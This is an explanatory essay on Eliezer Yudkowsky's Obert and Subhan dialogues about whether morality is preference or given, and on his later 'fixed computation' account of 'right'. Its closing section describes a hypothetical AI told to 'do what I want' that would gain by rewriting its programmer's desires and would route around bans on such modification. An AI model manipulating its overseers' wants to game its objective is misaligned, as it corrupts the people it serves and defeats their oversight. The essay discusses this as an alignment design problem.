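# Obert and Subhan: Yudkowsky's dialogues on whether morality is given or preference

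## Where the dialogues come from and the questions they were meant to answer

Obert and Subhan are the two speakers in a pair of short philosophical dialogues by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. He published *Is Morality Preference?* on 5 July 2008 and *Is Morality Given?* the next day, both on Overcoming Bias, a blog he then shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Subhan argues that there is no morality distinct from what people want, while Obert argues that changing what people want or believe does not change what is right. They discuss examples including pie, wartime Germany, pizza toppings and a species of murderous aliens, but neither persuades the other.

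Their subject is metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, what could make them true and how anyone could know them. Working out which acts are right is a different job. Whether to steal from banks and give the money to the deserving poor is an ordinary moral question, in the example that LessWrong's *Metaethics* page uses; a metaethical question would be what kind of stuff goodness is. (LessWrong is the discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's blog posts.)

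Yudkowsky posted nearly every day in the summer of 2008, and from late June he wrote about morality. On 26 June he argued that no argument could persuade every possible mind, since a mind is a physical device and someone could always build another that responds differently. On 29 June he asked his readers what they would do if they came to believe that nothing was right or wrong. The two dialogues came next, after *The Bedrock of Fairness* on 3 July and *Moral Complexities* on 4 July. He did not give his own answer, that "right" names one fixed and very large computation, until *The Meaning of Right* on 29 July. LessWrong later collected the posts as the Metaethics Sequence. The LessWrong Wiki's *Metaethics sequence* lists the dialogues ninth and tenth and *The Meaning of Right* twenty-sixth.

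One reader commented under *Is Morality Given?* that both theories were obviously wrong and asked why Yudkowsky did not simply say what morality is. Yudkowsky had already explained his reason, which was that answers are no use to people who do not yet have the questions. According to LessWrong, he worried that the sequence had failed to convey its central point.

### A pie in a forest clearing

Three strangers called Xannon, Yancy and Zaire wander into a clearing and find a blueberry pie. They agree at once to divide it fairly. Yancy takes that to mean a third each. Zaire says that because he is hungry, a fair division gives him half and the others a quarter each.

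Xannon tries to settle the matter fairly by averaging everyone's opinions with equal weight. Two people want Zaire to have 1/3 and one wants him to have 1/2, so he gets (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2) ÷ 3, or 14/36, and the others get 11/36 each. Nobody accepts this. Zaire objects to the weights. He sees two theories of fairness, his and theirs, and thinks his is a hundred times as good, so Xannon's method would give him almost half. But a dispute over the weights is also a dispute over what is fair, so it would have to be settled by another round of averaging, which would need weights too.

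Yancy objects for a different reason, which is that the proposal of a third each already took Zaire's wishes into account, and counting them again rewards whoever asks for the most. The arithmetic supports this. If Zaire had claimed the whole pie, as a commenter under the post suggested he might, the average would have given him 5/9, more than the half he asked for.

So Yancy wants to stop the regress at the first step by saying that a fair division is an even one, regardless of who agrees to it. Yancy argues that if all three had grown up believing that men should get twice as much pie as women, they would have split the pie unevenly without objection, and the split would still have been unfair. Xannon asks where this fairness could be if it is not in anyone's mind. Zaire thinks there is nothing to look for, and compares the dispute to two monkeys who want the same banana, where the one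 who doesn't get it appeals to morality.

Xannon answers Zaire that moral talk affects third parties in a way that merely wanting something does not. When a murderer corners a victim in an alley, the victim's plea, unlike the murderer's, can win over a passer-by. Yancy isn't satisfied with this either, because the murderer would be in the wrong even if nobody passed by.

Two days later Yudkowsky explained that he had meant Yancy to stand for morality as raw fact, Zaire for morality as raw whim and Xannon for one attempt at a compromise, and that he agreed with none of them. Many readers had focused on the details instead, suggesting that Zaire might really be starving or that whoever baked the pie should decide. When Yudkowsky brought the trio back in a later essay, *By Which It May Be Judged*, he closed these loopholes. The three spot the pie at exactly the same instant, it lies in unclaimed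 territory, and Zaire now wants all of it.

The comments explain why Yudkowsky wrote the dialogues. He was working toward what he called Friendly AI, a superintelligent machine that would act well, and people kept asking him "Friendly to who?" or remarking that he apparently got to decide what "Friendly" meant. A machine needs a definite specification of what to compute. A commenter called Eneasz proposed that some desires help the human race and others hurt it, and that people could discover which is which as they discover any other fact. Yudkowsky replied that this only moved the problem to the words "help" and "hurt". The "bedrock" in the title is the point where someone stops moving the problem to other words.

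Yudkowsky's exchange with another commenter, Paul Gowder, went deeper. Gowder suggested that the machine should work out what people would conclude if they responded properly to reasons. Yudkowsky asked which reasons he meant, since for every possible mind that treats some fact as a reason to value a thing, another possible mind treats the same fact as a reason to value its opposite. Gowder replied that either ideal reasoners would eventually converge, in which case the machine should copy the process by which they converge, or they would not, in which case one might as well flip a coin. Neither refuted the other's point in that exchange, and much of the later argument over Yudkowsky's metaethics returns to this disagreement.

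### The questions in *Moral Complexities*

In the short post *Moral Complexities*, Yudkowsky observes that arguments about morality tend to depend on two intuitions: morality-as-preference, which equates morality with what people want, and morality-as-given, which treats it as something that nobody can change by changing people. He lists awkward questions for each, and the two dialogues work through them. Obert questions Subhan in the dialogue of 5 July, and Subhan questions Obert in the dialogue of 6 July.

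A believer in morality-as-preference first has to explain why "I want the pie" and "it is right that I should get the pie" seem to mean different things, and why people argue for them in different ways. People don't ask a friend for evidence that he wants some pie, but if he claims a right to it they may well ask for some, and "because I want it" won't do much to persuade them.

Yudkowsky next asks when and why people change their terminal values, the things they value for their own sake. Money is usually not one of these, since most people want it for what it buys. Someone who turns against a policy after seeing its results has revised a belief about means, which poses no problem for Subhan's side. But someone who comes to care about the suffering of people he used to ignore seems to have changed one of his ends. Was he mistaken before? Yudkowsky asks whether "moral error" and "moral progress"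 refer to anything if morality is preference. He also asks why anyone would want to change what they want, since acquiring different wants looks like a loss when judged by the wants they have now.

The remaining difficulty for the view that morality is preference is that people do things they know they shouldn't, and want things they know are wrong. If "wrong" just meant "unwanted", this should be nearly impossible. Saying that one want beat another doesn't explain why the person sides with the want that lost, or why they feel guilty afterwards when a diner who ordered the wrong pizza would only feel annoyed.

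Here Yudkowsky asks whether morality-as-preference adds up to moral normality. He means the ordinary judgments that a theory of morality ought to preserve, such as that wanting to murder someone does not make it right. The phrase adapts the novelist Greg Egan's line "it all adds up to normality." Apples, for example, kept falling after physicists revised their theory of gravity. Whether this is a reasonable demand to make of morality is open to dispute. A commenter under *Is Morality Given?* argued that an external moral reality was once the best explanation of people's moral feelings, that evolutionary psychology and game theory have since supplied a better one, and that nobody should now insist on a theory that preserves the old impression. That seems a fair argument against preserving the sense that morality comes from outside, but it has much less force against preserving the judgment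 about murder.

Morality-as-given gets four questions, and they are at least as hard.

If morality does not depend on people, then everyone might have false moral beliefs, bad methods for correcting them, and bad methods for choosing between methods. Morality would exist, but people would have no way to discover it. Yudkowsky asks how this would differ from finding a stone tablet carved with an appalling command and no reason for it.

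The tablet raises a problem similar to the Euthyphro dilemma, named after the dialogue in which Plato has Socrates ask whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. If they love it because it is holy, then it was holy without them and their love doesn't explain why. But if their love makes it holy, then cruelty would have been holy if they had loved it. Philosophers usually use the dilemma against the idea that morality rests on God's commands, but Subhan will use it against any morality that stands above human preference.

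How could anyone detect a moral truth? A world in which some moral claim is true ought to differ somehow from a world in which it is false. If that difference has no observable effects, it is a mystery how people found out about it. A commenter under *Is Morality Given?* made a comparison with eyesight, saying it is clear enough why evolution would favor creatures that can see light, but asking what selection pressure could have produced an ability to see morality.

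If morality owes nothing to human nature, it is a large coincidence that it looks so much like a product of evolution. Most people agree that it is better to be happy than sad, and they think well of love and of looking after children. We would expect natural selection to give a social primate similar attitudes whether or not they were correct. Yudkowsky uses the word "godshatter" for the many separate desires that humans ended up with instead of a single desire to leave descendants.

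Yudkowsky asks whether anything would stop him from constructing an alien mind that makes different moral judgments. If such a mind knew every fact, had heard every argument and still approved of murder, Obert's side would have to call it mistaken and say where the mistake is. But Gowder pointed out under *Is Morality Given?* that appealing to such minds risks proving too much, since some possible minds also do arithmetic and logic differently, and few people conclude from this that arithmetic is a matter of taste. Subhan's side therefore needs a reason for treating morality as a special case.

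### Where the two characters stand

Philosophers have a few standard positions on questions like these, which can be illustrated with the sentence "murder is wrong". A moral realist thinks the sentence is true independently of anyone's attitudes. A relativist thinks it is true or false only relative to the standards of some person or group. An expressivist thinks it expresses the speaker's disapproval rather than describing anything. An error theorist, following the philosopher J. L. Mackie, thinks the speaker is trying to state an objective moral fact, but that the sentence is false because no such facts exist.

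Obert is a realist, though he declines to say what the moral facts consist of. Subhan is harder to place. He rejects realism, but he thinks a person who says "it is right for me to get some pie" is making a claim about what the listener wants, and that this claim may be true. This puts him closer to relativism than to expressivism or error theory. Zaire sounds like an error theorist when he says that everyone who talks about fairness shares the same delusion, but Yancy gets no answer when he asks what the delusion is about.

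Positions that deny realism are also called anti-realism. *Moral Anti-Realism*, a later series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the strongest argument for anti-realism may be that moral reasoning can remain satisfying after one gives up realism. Obert would want to see that demonstrated.

He also uses the open question argument, which the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore published in 1903. If someone defines "good" as a natural property, such as being what people desire, one can still sensibly ask whether things with that property are good. By contrast, nobody who understands the words can sensibly ask whether bachelors are unmarried. Moore concluded that "good" does not mean any such property. The argument probably shows less than he thought, because a question can also stay open through ignorance, as when people sensibly asked whether water was H2O. Zaire had made nearly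 the reverse argument to Yancy, saying that if "fair" simply means "equal division", Yancy should say "equal division" and drop the extra word.

Readers commonly take "Obert" and "Subhan" as short for "objective" and "subjective". This is a natural inference, but Yudkowsky doesn't explain the names in either dialogue. In a note at the head of *Is Morality Given?*, he warns that neither speaker represents his position and that they stand for "different sides of the questions I hope to answer". Some readers still judged which side had won. When LessWrong's readers worked through the old posts again in 2012, one of them wrote in the thread *[SEQ RERUN] Is Morality Given?* that Obert's failure to produce good replies looked like a strong argument for anti-realism. The same reader doubted that Yudkowsky had intended it as one, and wondered whether he had simply written Obert to be slow.

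## What Subhan and Obert argue, and where each gets stuck

### Wanting pie and having a right to it

Subhan opens the first dialogue by claiming that morality is not separate from what people want. Obert objects that he would believe a visitor who said he wanted a slice of pie but might doubt one who claimed a right to it, so the two statements can hardly mean the same thing. Subhan answers that the visitor who claims a right to the pie is asserting that Obert wants him to have some. Obert asks why he would need anyone to tell him what he wants. Subhan replies that nobody knows all the consequences of their own wants, and that the visitor is reminding Obert that he wants hungry people to eat.

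Being moved only by desire doesn't make people selfish, since someone can desire another person's good. In Philosophy Now's *An Amoral Manifesto Part II*, the philosopher Joel Marks, who gave up believing in morality, holds that desire alone moves people but denies that this is egoism.

Subhan's translation has a problem that Obert doesn't raise. Suppose an abolitionist tells a slaveholder that slavery is wrong, and the slaveholder has no want that freeing his slaves would satisfy. On Subhan's account, the abolitionist has said something false. A commenter on *Is Morality Given?* suggested a milder version, in which "I want pie" and "I deserve pie" remain different claims, but nobody can understand or compare moral claims without looking at what real people feel and desire. This version is easier to believe, but Obert could accept it too, since many moral realists think people's desires matter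 a great deal to what is right.

Obert's own complaint is that people feel indignant when they don't get pie they think they have a right to, which is different from being annoyed at a stuck door. Subhan suggests that indignation evolved as a display that warns the person refusing about the consequences of offending the tribe and reminds onlookers that they too want the hungry to eat. He sees a social norm as a widely shared want.

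To rule out the tribe as the explanation, Obert points to Germans who hid Jews in their basements during the Second World War, against the wants of the society around them. Subhan says they may have identified with some other group, such as good Christians or humanitarians. Obert thinks people choose such groups by looking for others who share their moral beliefs, and he offers to bet on it. Subhan replies that, in any case, the desire to save lives was still the rescuer's own. Obert answers that a rescuer may dearly wish to stay out of it and keep his family safe, but hide the refugees because it is his duty. He adds that someone floating alone in a spacesuit, a thousand light-years from company, could feel the same difference between wanting and duty. Subhan suggests that a duty may be a want with a different emotional flavor.

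That reply holds up fairly well, because a difference in feeling can't settle whether morality is a preference. In the 2012 discussion thread *Seq Rerun Is Morality Preference*, a reader pointed out that "I want that" also differs from "that's yummy" in how it feels and when people use it, yet tastiness is still a preference.

Obert needs another difference between morality and preference, so he points out that people can order a different pizza topping tomorrow without guilt, but they can't choose to make murder good. Subhan answers that they can't choose their tastes either, since nobody can simply decide to make salad taste better than cheeseburgers. One of Yudkowsky's readers objected, partly as a joke, that eating half a dozen cheeseburgers laced with an emetic would do it. After that treatment, salad really would taste better to that person, and there would be nothing for them to be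 wrong about. But if a similar treatment made someone enjoy murder, most people would say that murder was exactly as wrong as before. Subhan's answer explains why people can't change their values at will, but it doesn't address Obert's point that changing them wouldn't make murder good.

### Moral progress and "ideal wants"

Obert thinks that when people change their moral views, they are correcting their beliefs about what is right. Subhan has to say that their wants have changed, and Obert asks why anyone would want their own wants to change.

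Subhan first tries to make the problem smaller. Someone who turns against communism after studying Russian history may only have changed his mind about means. Subhan challenges Obert to find a case where the terminal values themselves changed. Obert suggests a believer who disapproves of premarital sex because God forbids it, loses his faith and stops disapproving, without fear of hell having played any part. Subhan dismisses this as confusion about God. Obert then imagines arguing with a man whose society practices female circumcision. The man need not have any false beliefs about what it does to women. He has never considered their feelings, because he sees no obligation to care. Obert also cites the Old Testament's rule against women wearing men's clothes, which comes with no explanation of how it benefits women. (He says the penalty was death, though the verse in Deuteronomy only calls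 the practice an abomination.)

Obert makes his best argument in the first dialogue when Subhan asks, "So they wanted different things than you; what of it?" Obert answers that women got the vote because people said that society was doing them a great wrong, which opponents then had to justify. Had people said only "I would personally prefer to treat women better", an opponent could have replied that he preferred otherwise, with nothing to justify. Obert applies the same reasoning to slavery. A slaveholder who agrees that it would be wrong to enslave him and his family has to explain how it can be right to enslave people of a different color, but if morality is only preference, he can reply that he likes his own family better.

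Steven Pinker and Marian Tupy make a current version of this case, reproduced in the blog post *Pinker and Tupy tout worldwide progress, espouse an objective morality* (2026). They list Montesquieu's arguments against slavery, Beccaria's against judicial torture, Astell's against the oppression of women and Bentham's against cruelty to animals, and they stress that these writers gave reasons. Subhan could accept all of this as history. An argument can move people by showing that two of their own wants conflict. The question about color will trouble a slaveholder who already wants the same rules for everyone, but it may not trouble one who doesn't. Subhan suspects that this want is an instinct for fairness, while Obert calls it a triumph of three thousand years of moral philosophy.

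Then Subhan questions whether there has been any moral progress. Someone who wanders at random and compares each past position with the present one will seem to have been advancing toward the present all along. In a simple random walk, the typical distance between a past position and the current one grows with the square root of the number of steps between them, so more recent positions are on average closer to the current one. Past centuries would therefore tend to look worse by today's standards even if moral change had no direction, so the fact that they do is poor evidence of one, though it doesn't rule one out. In a follow-up post, Yudkowsky observed that people can imagine their descendants being morally wiser than they are. He was unsure about the moral status of chimpanzees, for instance, and could easily picture a later civilization condemning his own for how it treated them. He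 admitted that this didn't prove that earlier changes had been progress. Proving that would require showing that moral change has a direction and explaining what produces it.

Subhan says that people's values might shift in a consistent direction as they think of more arguments, depending on which arguments actually move them. He says one could even regard Obert as "computing a converging approximation" to his ideal wants, with meta-values that determine both what he values now and how he revises it. Subhan calls this psychologically unrealistic. He adds that the ideals would still be Obert's own, just as a person's favorite pizza topping may be one they haven't tasted yet.

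He treats this as a small point, but it changes his position a good deal. If what is right depends on ideal wants, then people can be mistaken about it and arguments can correct them, which restores much of the moral error and progress that Obert feared losing. Two people's ideal wants may still differ. Yudkowsky's own theory, which he presented later that month, starts from much the same idea.

Obert complains that whatever his mind does, Subhan can call it a still-more-modified want. He asks why a brain can't compute duties as well as desires, where a duty is something you must do whether you want to or not. Subhan calls this incoherent, because it has a brain wanting to do something whether it wants to or not. But it is incoherent only if "want" means the same thing both times. The German who hides refugees doesn't want to, in the sense that he dreads it, but he does want to, in the sense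 that he does it on purpose. If Subhan means only the second sense, then people always do what they want by definition, which doesn't show whether morality is preference.

### The Space Cannibals and the stone tablet

In *Is Morality Given?*, Subhan questions Obert, asking how he could detect that murder is wrong. Obert says that it seems wrong, just as the sky seems blue to a hunter-gatherer who knows nothing about light.

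Readers of the 2012 thread argued over the same demand. One said that moral claims without a test were like the claim that electrons repel each other out of hatred. Another offered a test in which a man tells his friend that it is wrong to shoot at a barrel because there is a child inside. The friend invites him to look, and he withdraws his claim when he finds the barrel empty. The first reader objected that this took the wrongness of shooting children for granted. The second replied that scientific experiments also take things for granted, starting with the existence of the apparatus. That is a good answer to anyone who insists on a moral test with no moral assumptions, but it is much less useful against someone who rejects the assumption about children.

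Subhan invents the Space Cannibals as beings that no fact or chain of reasoning would ever persuade that murder is wrong, or that they should modify themselves to see it differently. They evolved from carnivores and think killing is fun. Their society holds together because they never break an oath and because private assassination companies sell contracts for vengeance. When the authorities execute someone for driving through a traffic light, the others bid for the right to tear out the offender's throat. Obert doubts that such creatures are possible, and Subhan repeats Yudkowsky's point that someone could build a mind to respond in any way at all.

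Obert suggests that killing might be right on the aliens' world. Subhan then supposes that the aliens land on Earth and start slitting human throats, laughing. Obert now says they are mistaken. When Subhan asks which step of their reasoning is wrong, Obert guesses that they have a bad axiom.

This answer infuriates Subhan, but it has some merit. Subhan has given good reason to think that no argument could persuade every mind, but a mind that can't be persuaded can still be mistaken, just as a calculator wired to add incorrectly gives wrong sums. Obert's difficulty is that he can't say what makes the axiom bad, other than that he rejects it.

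Subhan then asks whether humans might be the ones who are irrevocably wrong about murder. If that is logically impossible, he says, Obert has admitted that human morality depends on the human constitution. If it is possible, he asks how such a morality would differ from a stone tablet that reads "Thou Shalt Murder" without justification.

The first half of this dilemma fails. Two and two can't make five, but nobody infers from this that human nature determines arithmetic. Obert could say that murder is wrong in every possible world, including those where everyone approves of it. A reader in *Seq Rerun Is Morality Preference* argued roughly this about slavery. He could easily imagine being a bad person who would rather send someone into slavery than drink a drop of lemon juice, but he couldn't imagine a world in which slavery was permissible. He was also more certain that slavery is wrong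 than he was of any theory that says only testable claims can be true. Another reader replied that this kind of certainty could still be a preference.

The tablet is harder to deal with. Obert would reject it because murder is plainly wrong. But if he knows this, he knows it through the same human moral sense that Subhan has just supposed to be defective, and he has nothing else to check that sense against.

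### Why obey morality at all?

Subhan next restates the Euthyphro dilemma with "morality" in place of "God". He argues that whatever standard people find, whether in the trends of the universe or the structure of logic, they can still ask why they should obey it. If they do obey, he concludes, that is their decision, and so their preference.

Obert replies that this doesn't follow, and he is right. A navigator decides whether to trust the chart, but that decision doesn't determine where the rocks are. Similarly, Obert's obedience to morality may depend on his drives even if they don't determine what morality requires. Subhan's argument therefore doesn't rule out a morality independent of those drives, though this doesn't show that one exists.

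That leaves the question of why anyone should obey. The British philosopher H. A. Prichard thought this question has no answer and needs none, as Thomas Hurka describes in *Prichard on Moral Obligation* (2014). Prichard held that moral duties don't derive from any other kind of "ought", and that the main reason people ought to keep their promises is just that they ought to. Obert would have done well to say this, because it explains why he needn't produce a further motive every time Subhan asks for one. But someone who believed in the stone tablet could likewise say that people ought to murder just because they ought to.

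Justin Clarke-Doane makes a related point in *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), which discusses a book by Timothy Williamson. He considers communities that live by rival sets of norms, each with its own counterpart of "ought". Both may speak truly, since they are talking about different properties, yet they clash over whether to kill someone. Someone who knows the facts about their own "ought" still has to decide what to do. This is worse for Obert than ordinary skepticism, because even a complete list of moral truths might leave Subhan's question open.

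Obert replies to Subhan that if someone gave him a pill that made him want to commit murder, murder would still be wrong. This defeats the theory that an act is right whenever the person doing it wants to do it, but not every theory that bases morality on wants. Before taking the pill, Obert wants there to be no murders, including any he would commit afterwards, so he can condemn those murders by his current values. Subhan never makes this point, which Yudkowsky later emphasized.

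### The coincidence

Subhan then points out the coincidence that morality approves of things, such as love and happiness, that natural selection would have led people to value anyway. Obert suggests that humans may have made mistakes about morality, but if he gives up love and happiness as mistakes, he loses his main advantage, common sense. He then suggests that humans can perceive morality only because they were lucky enough to evolve in harmony with it. Subhan replies "Horsemanure", and Obert admits that the idea wasn't very plausible.

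The commenter on *Is Morality Given?* who preferred evolutionary explanations of moral feeling went further than Subhan. If those explanations are complete, murder would seem wrong whether or not independent moral facts existed, so its seeming wrong is no evidence that they exist. In that case, Obert couldn't know moral truths, at least not through his intuitions.

Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, gave the best-known academic version in 2006 and called it a Darwinian dilemma for realists. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, and a realist must explain how that influence relates to the independent truth about value. If there is no relation, it would be remarkable luck if human values had ended up anywhere near the truth. The realist may say instead that ancestors who grasped the truth survived better. Street replies with a simpler explanation, that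 creatures who valued the survival of their children left more descendants, whether or not anything was truly valuable.

The realist David Enoch answered in 2010 that our values could be connected to moral truths without anyone having perceived those truths. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection favors creatures that value what helps them survive, so they will tend to value something that really is good. This explains the match much better than Obert's appeal to luck, but the assumption that survival is good is itself a moral belief of the kind under suspicion. A Space Cannibal could assume that killing is good and conclude that natural selection, by making his species enjoy killing, had led them to value something that really is good.

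Street and Subhan have shown that Obert has trouble explaining how he would know about moral facts, which is a serious problem for someone so sure that murder is wrong. They haven't shown that moral facts don't exist.

### Common sense and the incomplete reduction

When pressed, Obert says that even if morality were only preference, he would still prefer to act as if it were real. Philosophers call this kind of policy fictionalism. In *Beyond the Surf and Spray*, Marks contrasts it with his own "desirism", under which people would drop moral talk altogether and find out what they really want. Subhan would side with Marks. He compares Obert to an atheist who still behaves as though God were watching, and says that such a person is failing to take responsibility. Obert finds this Subhan's most compelling argument so far because it is a moral one. It is an odd argument for Subhan to use, since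 by his own theory he is only reminding Obert of something Obert wants.

Obert still won't agree that wanting to murder someone makes it right, and he puts a version of Moore's open question to Subhan by asking what makes following human preferences right. Subhan accuses him of arguing from definitions and appealing to consequences. Neither charge seems fair, because Obert's evidence is about how people use the word "right", and a theory of what a word means has to fit how people use it. But this evidence can't show that the word applies to anything in the world. An error theorist could accept everything Obert says about meaning and still conclude that all moral claims are false.

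Psychologists can test whether most people share Obert's view of morality. In 2008 Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley asked participants whether, when someone disagreed with them about a statement, one of the two must be mistaken. The participants treated ethical statements almost like factual ones and very differently from matters of taste, though their answers varied from issue to issue. Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright argued in 2020 that such questions don't measure belief in objective morality well. When they offered participants a fuller range of positions, most leaned toward some form of anti-realism. So Obert can't safely claim that realism is common sense. His judgment about murder is easier to defend, because one can reject realism and still deny that wanting to kill makes killing right.

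People may also mean different things by "right." In *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, Luke Muehlhauser begins with the puzzle about a tree that falls where nobody can hear it. The tree makes a sound if "sound" means vibrations in the air, but not if it means an experience in someone's brain. If "right" is ambiguous in a similar way, Subhan and Obert could each be describing how some people talk.

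By the end Obert concedes that Subhan's view is much easier to fit into a universe made of quarks. His last objection is that Subhan's reduction is incomplete. To reduce something is to explain it in terms of simpler things, as physicists explain heat by the motion of molecules. A good reduction of heat still has to account for why fires burn people. Subhan explains morality by wants, but his explanation leaves nothing that stays wrong when the wants change. Joshua Greene, who studied both moral psychology and philosophy, argued in his doctoral dissertation that nothing needs to stay wrong in this way. He thought that evolution and psychology explain why moral realism seems true when it isn't, and that people would quarrel less if they stopped talking as though it were true. Subhan could accept Greene's view, but he would then have to give up the claim that he had explained what people mean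 by "right".

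## Yudkowsky's answer: "right" names a fixed computation

Obert's last complaint was that, under Subhan's explanation of morality, nothing stays wrong when people's wants change. Yudkowsky thought some things do stay wrong, and in *The Meaning of Right* he tried to explain this without adding anything to a universe made of quarks. He first asked the factual question of how a human brain comes to label an act "right", and then asked what rightness is.

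### From the child on the tracks to a planning machine

A train is heading toward a child strapped to the rails, and flipping a switch would stop the train. If someone should save the child, then other things being equal they should flip the switch. If pressing a button pulls a string that flips the switch, they should press the button. Rightness passes backward from the outcome to the acts that cause it. Yudkowsky thinks this holds even for moralities of duty, since a person with a duty to save the child has to know what the button does. In his youth he seriously doubted whether human life had any value, but it never occurred to him to doubt that if he should save the child, he should press the button.

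The chain of reasons has to end somewhere. If the child should live because she may become a great scientist, you can ask why that would be good. If you stop asking too soon, you are vulnerable to what Yudkowsky calls a moral mugging, in which a stranger says you should give him your wallet because then he will have your money, and he should have your money.

To explain where the rightness at the end of the chain comes from, Yudkowsky argues that even people who claim to know nothing about morality know something about it. They would reject "do whatever Emperor Ming says" as a complete account of what is right, and they couldn't reject it if "right" meant nothing to them. This is a fair point about meaning, but it doesn't refute error theory.

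Yudkowsky then describes a simple machine for saving children. It searches a model of its surroundings in two directions. It works forward from its possible actions, marking every situation it could reach. It also works backward from situations in which the child lives, labeling whatever leads to them "leads-to-child-living". Where the two searches meet, they connect a possible action to the child's survival, and the machine takes that action.

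Suppose that jumping in the air would save the child. This is partly an empirical fact about how the machine's surroundings work, and partly the logical fact that, in surroundings like those, the procedure that traces back from the child's survival labels jumping. The label can be correct even if the machine never jumps. If it saves her by stomping its left foot instead, it is still true that jumping would have saved her.

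Yudkowsky proposes that "should" is how a much more elaborate procedure of this kind feels to the person whose brain carries it out. People also reason about rightness as they do about other properties. For example, if they find that taking a waterskin was a good idea on three hunts, they conclude that it is a good idea in general. This may look like a mistake, because they treat something their brains compute as though it belonged to the world.

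Yudkowsky answers with an example from arithmetic, in which people automatically see what remainder a group of objects leaves when divided by five, without knowing how to divide or even count. Since 17 = 3 × 5 + 2, a group of 17 objects would look to them like a pair. They would be wrong to think this quality was a physical ingredient of the objects, like electric charge, but "those objects have remainder 2" would still be true, and anyone who said 3 would be mistaken. They could also discover general laws, such as that any number that leaves 7 when divided by ten leaves 2 when divided by five, because 10k + 7 = 5(2k + 1) + 2.

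The example shows that people can be right or wrong about a property that isn't a separate physical thing. It gives less support to the claim that rightness is such a property, because division by five is an exact procedure and nobody has written down the procedure for "right". Yudkowsky replies that statements about a computation's results can be true as long as the computation is "more or less" stable.

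### The murder pill

For the machine, "leads-to-child-living" could replace "should". For a human, Yudkowsky says, the replacement would be an enormous sentence covering whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and in control of their own lives, whether justice was served, and many other things. Nobody can write it out, because nobody can inspect their own brain well enough. The sentence would also include the arguments that would change the speaker's mind if they heard them. A person's present moral opinions therefore only approximate what they would conclude after hearing all those arguments, so those opinions can be mistaken and can improve.

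So far this resembles the "ideal wants" that Subhan offered Obert. Yudkowsky's main addition comes from *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, published a month earlier. In it, an illustrator called Fred assumes that a bug-eyed monster would be attracted to human women, because anyone can see that they have soft skin. Fred treats sexiness as a function of the woman alone, Sexiness(entity), when it also depends on the admirer, Sexiness(admirer, entity). A one-place function, which takes a single input, is fine if it is clear which function is meant. "Sexy by Fred's present standards" takes only an entity as input, and it gives the same answers whoever uses it.

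"Right" can be treated in either way:

- Right₂(person, situation) looks up the person's standards and applies them to the situation.
- Right₁(situation) applies one particular set of standards, whoever is present.

Now suppose someone slips Yudkowsky the pill that Obert described, and that it makes him approve of killing people as well as want to.

| | Before the pill | After the pill |
|---|---|---|
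| Right₂(Yudkowsky, murder) | wrong | right |
| Right₁(murder) | wrong | wrong |

The pill changes the result of the two-place function because it changes the person that function takes as an input. It doesn't affect the one-place function, which doesn't take a person as an input. Yudkowsky says he means the one-place function by "right". If he took the pill, he might well commit murder, but something other than morality would then be controlling his actions.

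He adds that judging the imagined murders with his present brain doesn't fully explain the result. "Tasty" depends on a person's tastes at the time, which is why the laced cheeseburgers really could make salad taste better. If "right" worked the same way, a person could look forward to a pill that would make their murders right. Almost nobody reasons this way about murder, which is good evidence that "right" is not a two-place word with the speaker's future self as its first input.

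### The reply to Moore, and the minds no argument will reach

Moore would ask whether the things this function approves of are really good. In reply, Yudkowsky borrows the programming idea of a pointer, a stored reference to where a program can find something. He treats "that big function" and "right" as two pointers to the same computation. If people could replace each phrase with everything it stands for, they would get the same enormous sentence twice, and Moore's question would become whether A is A. Yudkowsky thinks "Why is happiness good?" already feels a little like "Why does 4 = 4?", whereas "Why does 2 + 2 = 4?" leaves something to work out.

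That comparison doesn't fully answer Moore, whose point was that such questions feel open. The explanation has to be that people can't see where the pointers lead, as Yudkowsky made explicit in *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012). He said that even if he could write out the whole function, readers would still feel inclined to ask whether it was really right, because a written description is nothing like the form in which their brains carry out the computation. This explains how the question could feel open even if his theory is true, but it doesn't show that the theory is true, since the question would also feel open if he had described the wrong function.

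Yudkowsky admits he can't provide a morality that would persuade every possible mind. His standard example is a paperclip maximizer, an imagined machine designed only to increase the number of paperclips in the universe. It could understand every moral argument without being moved by any of them. He sees "much cause to hope for overlap" among people with ordinary brains, since they share an evolved psychology and even their disagreements about values might disappear if they knew more. But if one of the three people who found the pie is a psychopath who demands all of it, there may be nothing to say except that fairness is a third each, which is much the same as what Yancy said in the clearing.

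### An AI that does what its programmer wants

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, read the post and asked whether Yudkowsky meant that "I should X" means "I would attempt to X were I fully informed". Yudkowsky thought that if a professional had understood him this way, he had better explain himself again. He did so on 8 August 2008 in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, which begins with an AI built on the principle "Do what I want." It scores possible worlds like this:

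| What the programmer wants | 20 units of X exist | 30 units of Y exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wants X weakly | +20 | 0 |
| Wants Y strongly | 0 | +60 |

In these figures, each unit of something the programmer wants weakly is worth one point, and each unit of something he wants strongly is worth two. At first he wants X, which is hard to obtain. Y is something easy to make and long-lasting, such as iron atoms. The AI can score 20 by producing X, or it can score 60 by altering the programmer's brain so that he strongly wants iron atoms and then making plenty of them.

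Yudkowsky thinks no patch would fix this. Even if the AI ignored how strongly the programmer wants things, it would still gain by making him want something it could almost certainly supply. Forbidding it to modify him at all would rule out talking to him, since conversation changes people's brains. If only some kinds of modification were forbidden, it would look for others.

One commenter suggested that the AI should hold the programmer's desires constant and count only improvements in how well the world meets them. This replaces the two-place function with a one-place function, and it would remove the AI's reason to rewrite the programmer's desires. But if the programmer wanted X only because he didn't know it was poisonous, the AI would keep supplying it after he found out. Yudkowsky needs something that stays fixed when a pill changes a person's wants but still allows for what the person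 would learn from facts and good arguments.

Another reader doubted that people object to acquiring wants that are easier to satisfy, since ascetics try to do this and many people would take a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Someone replied that these people change their means but keep their ends. That seems right about the juice drinkers, who would be drinking it for health and enjoyment, but less clearly right about an ascetic who hopes to stop caring about enjoyment at all.

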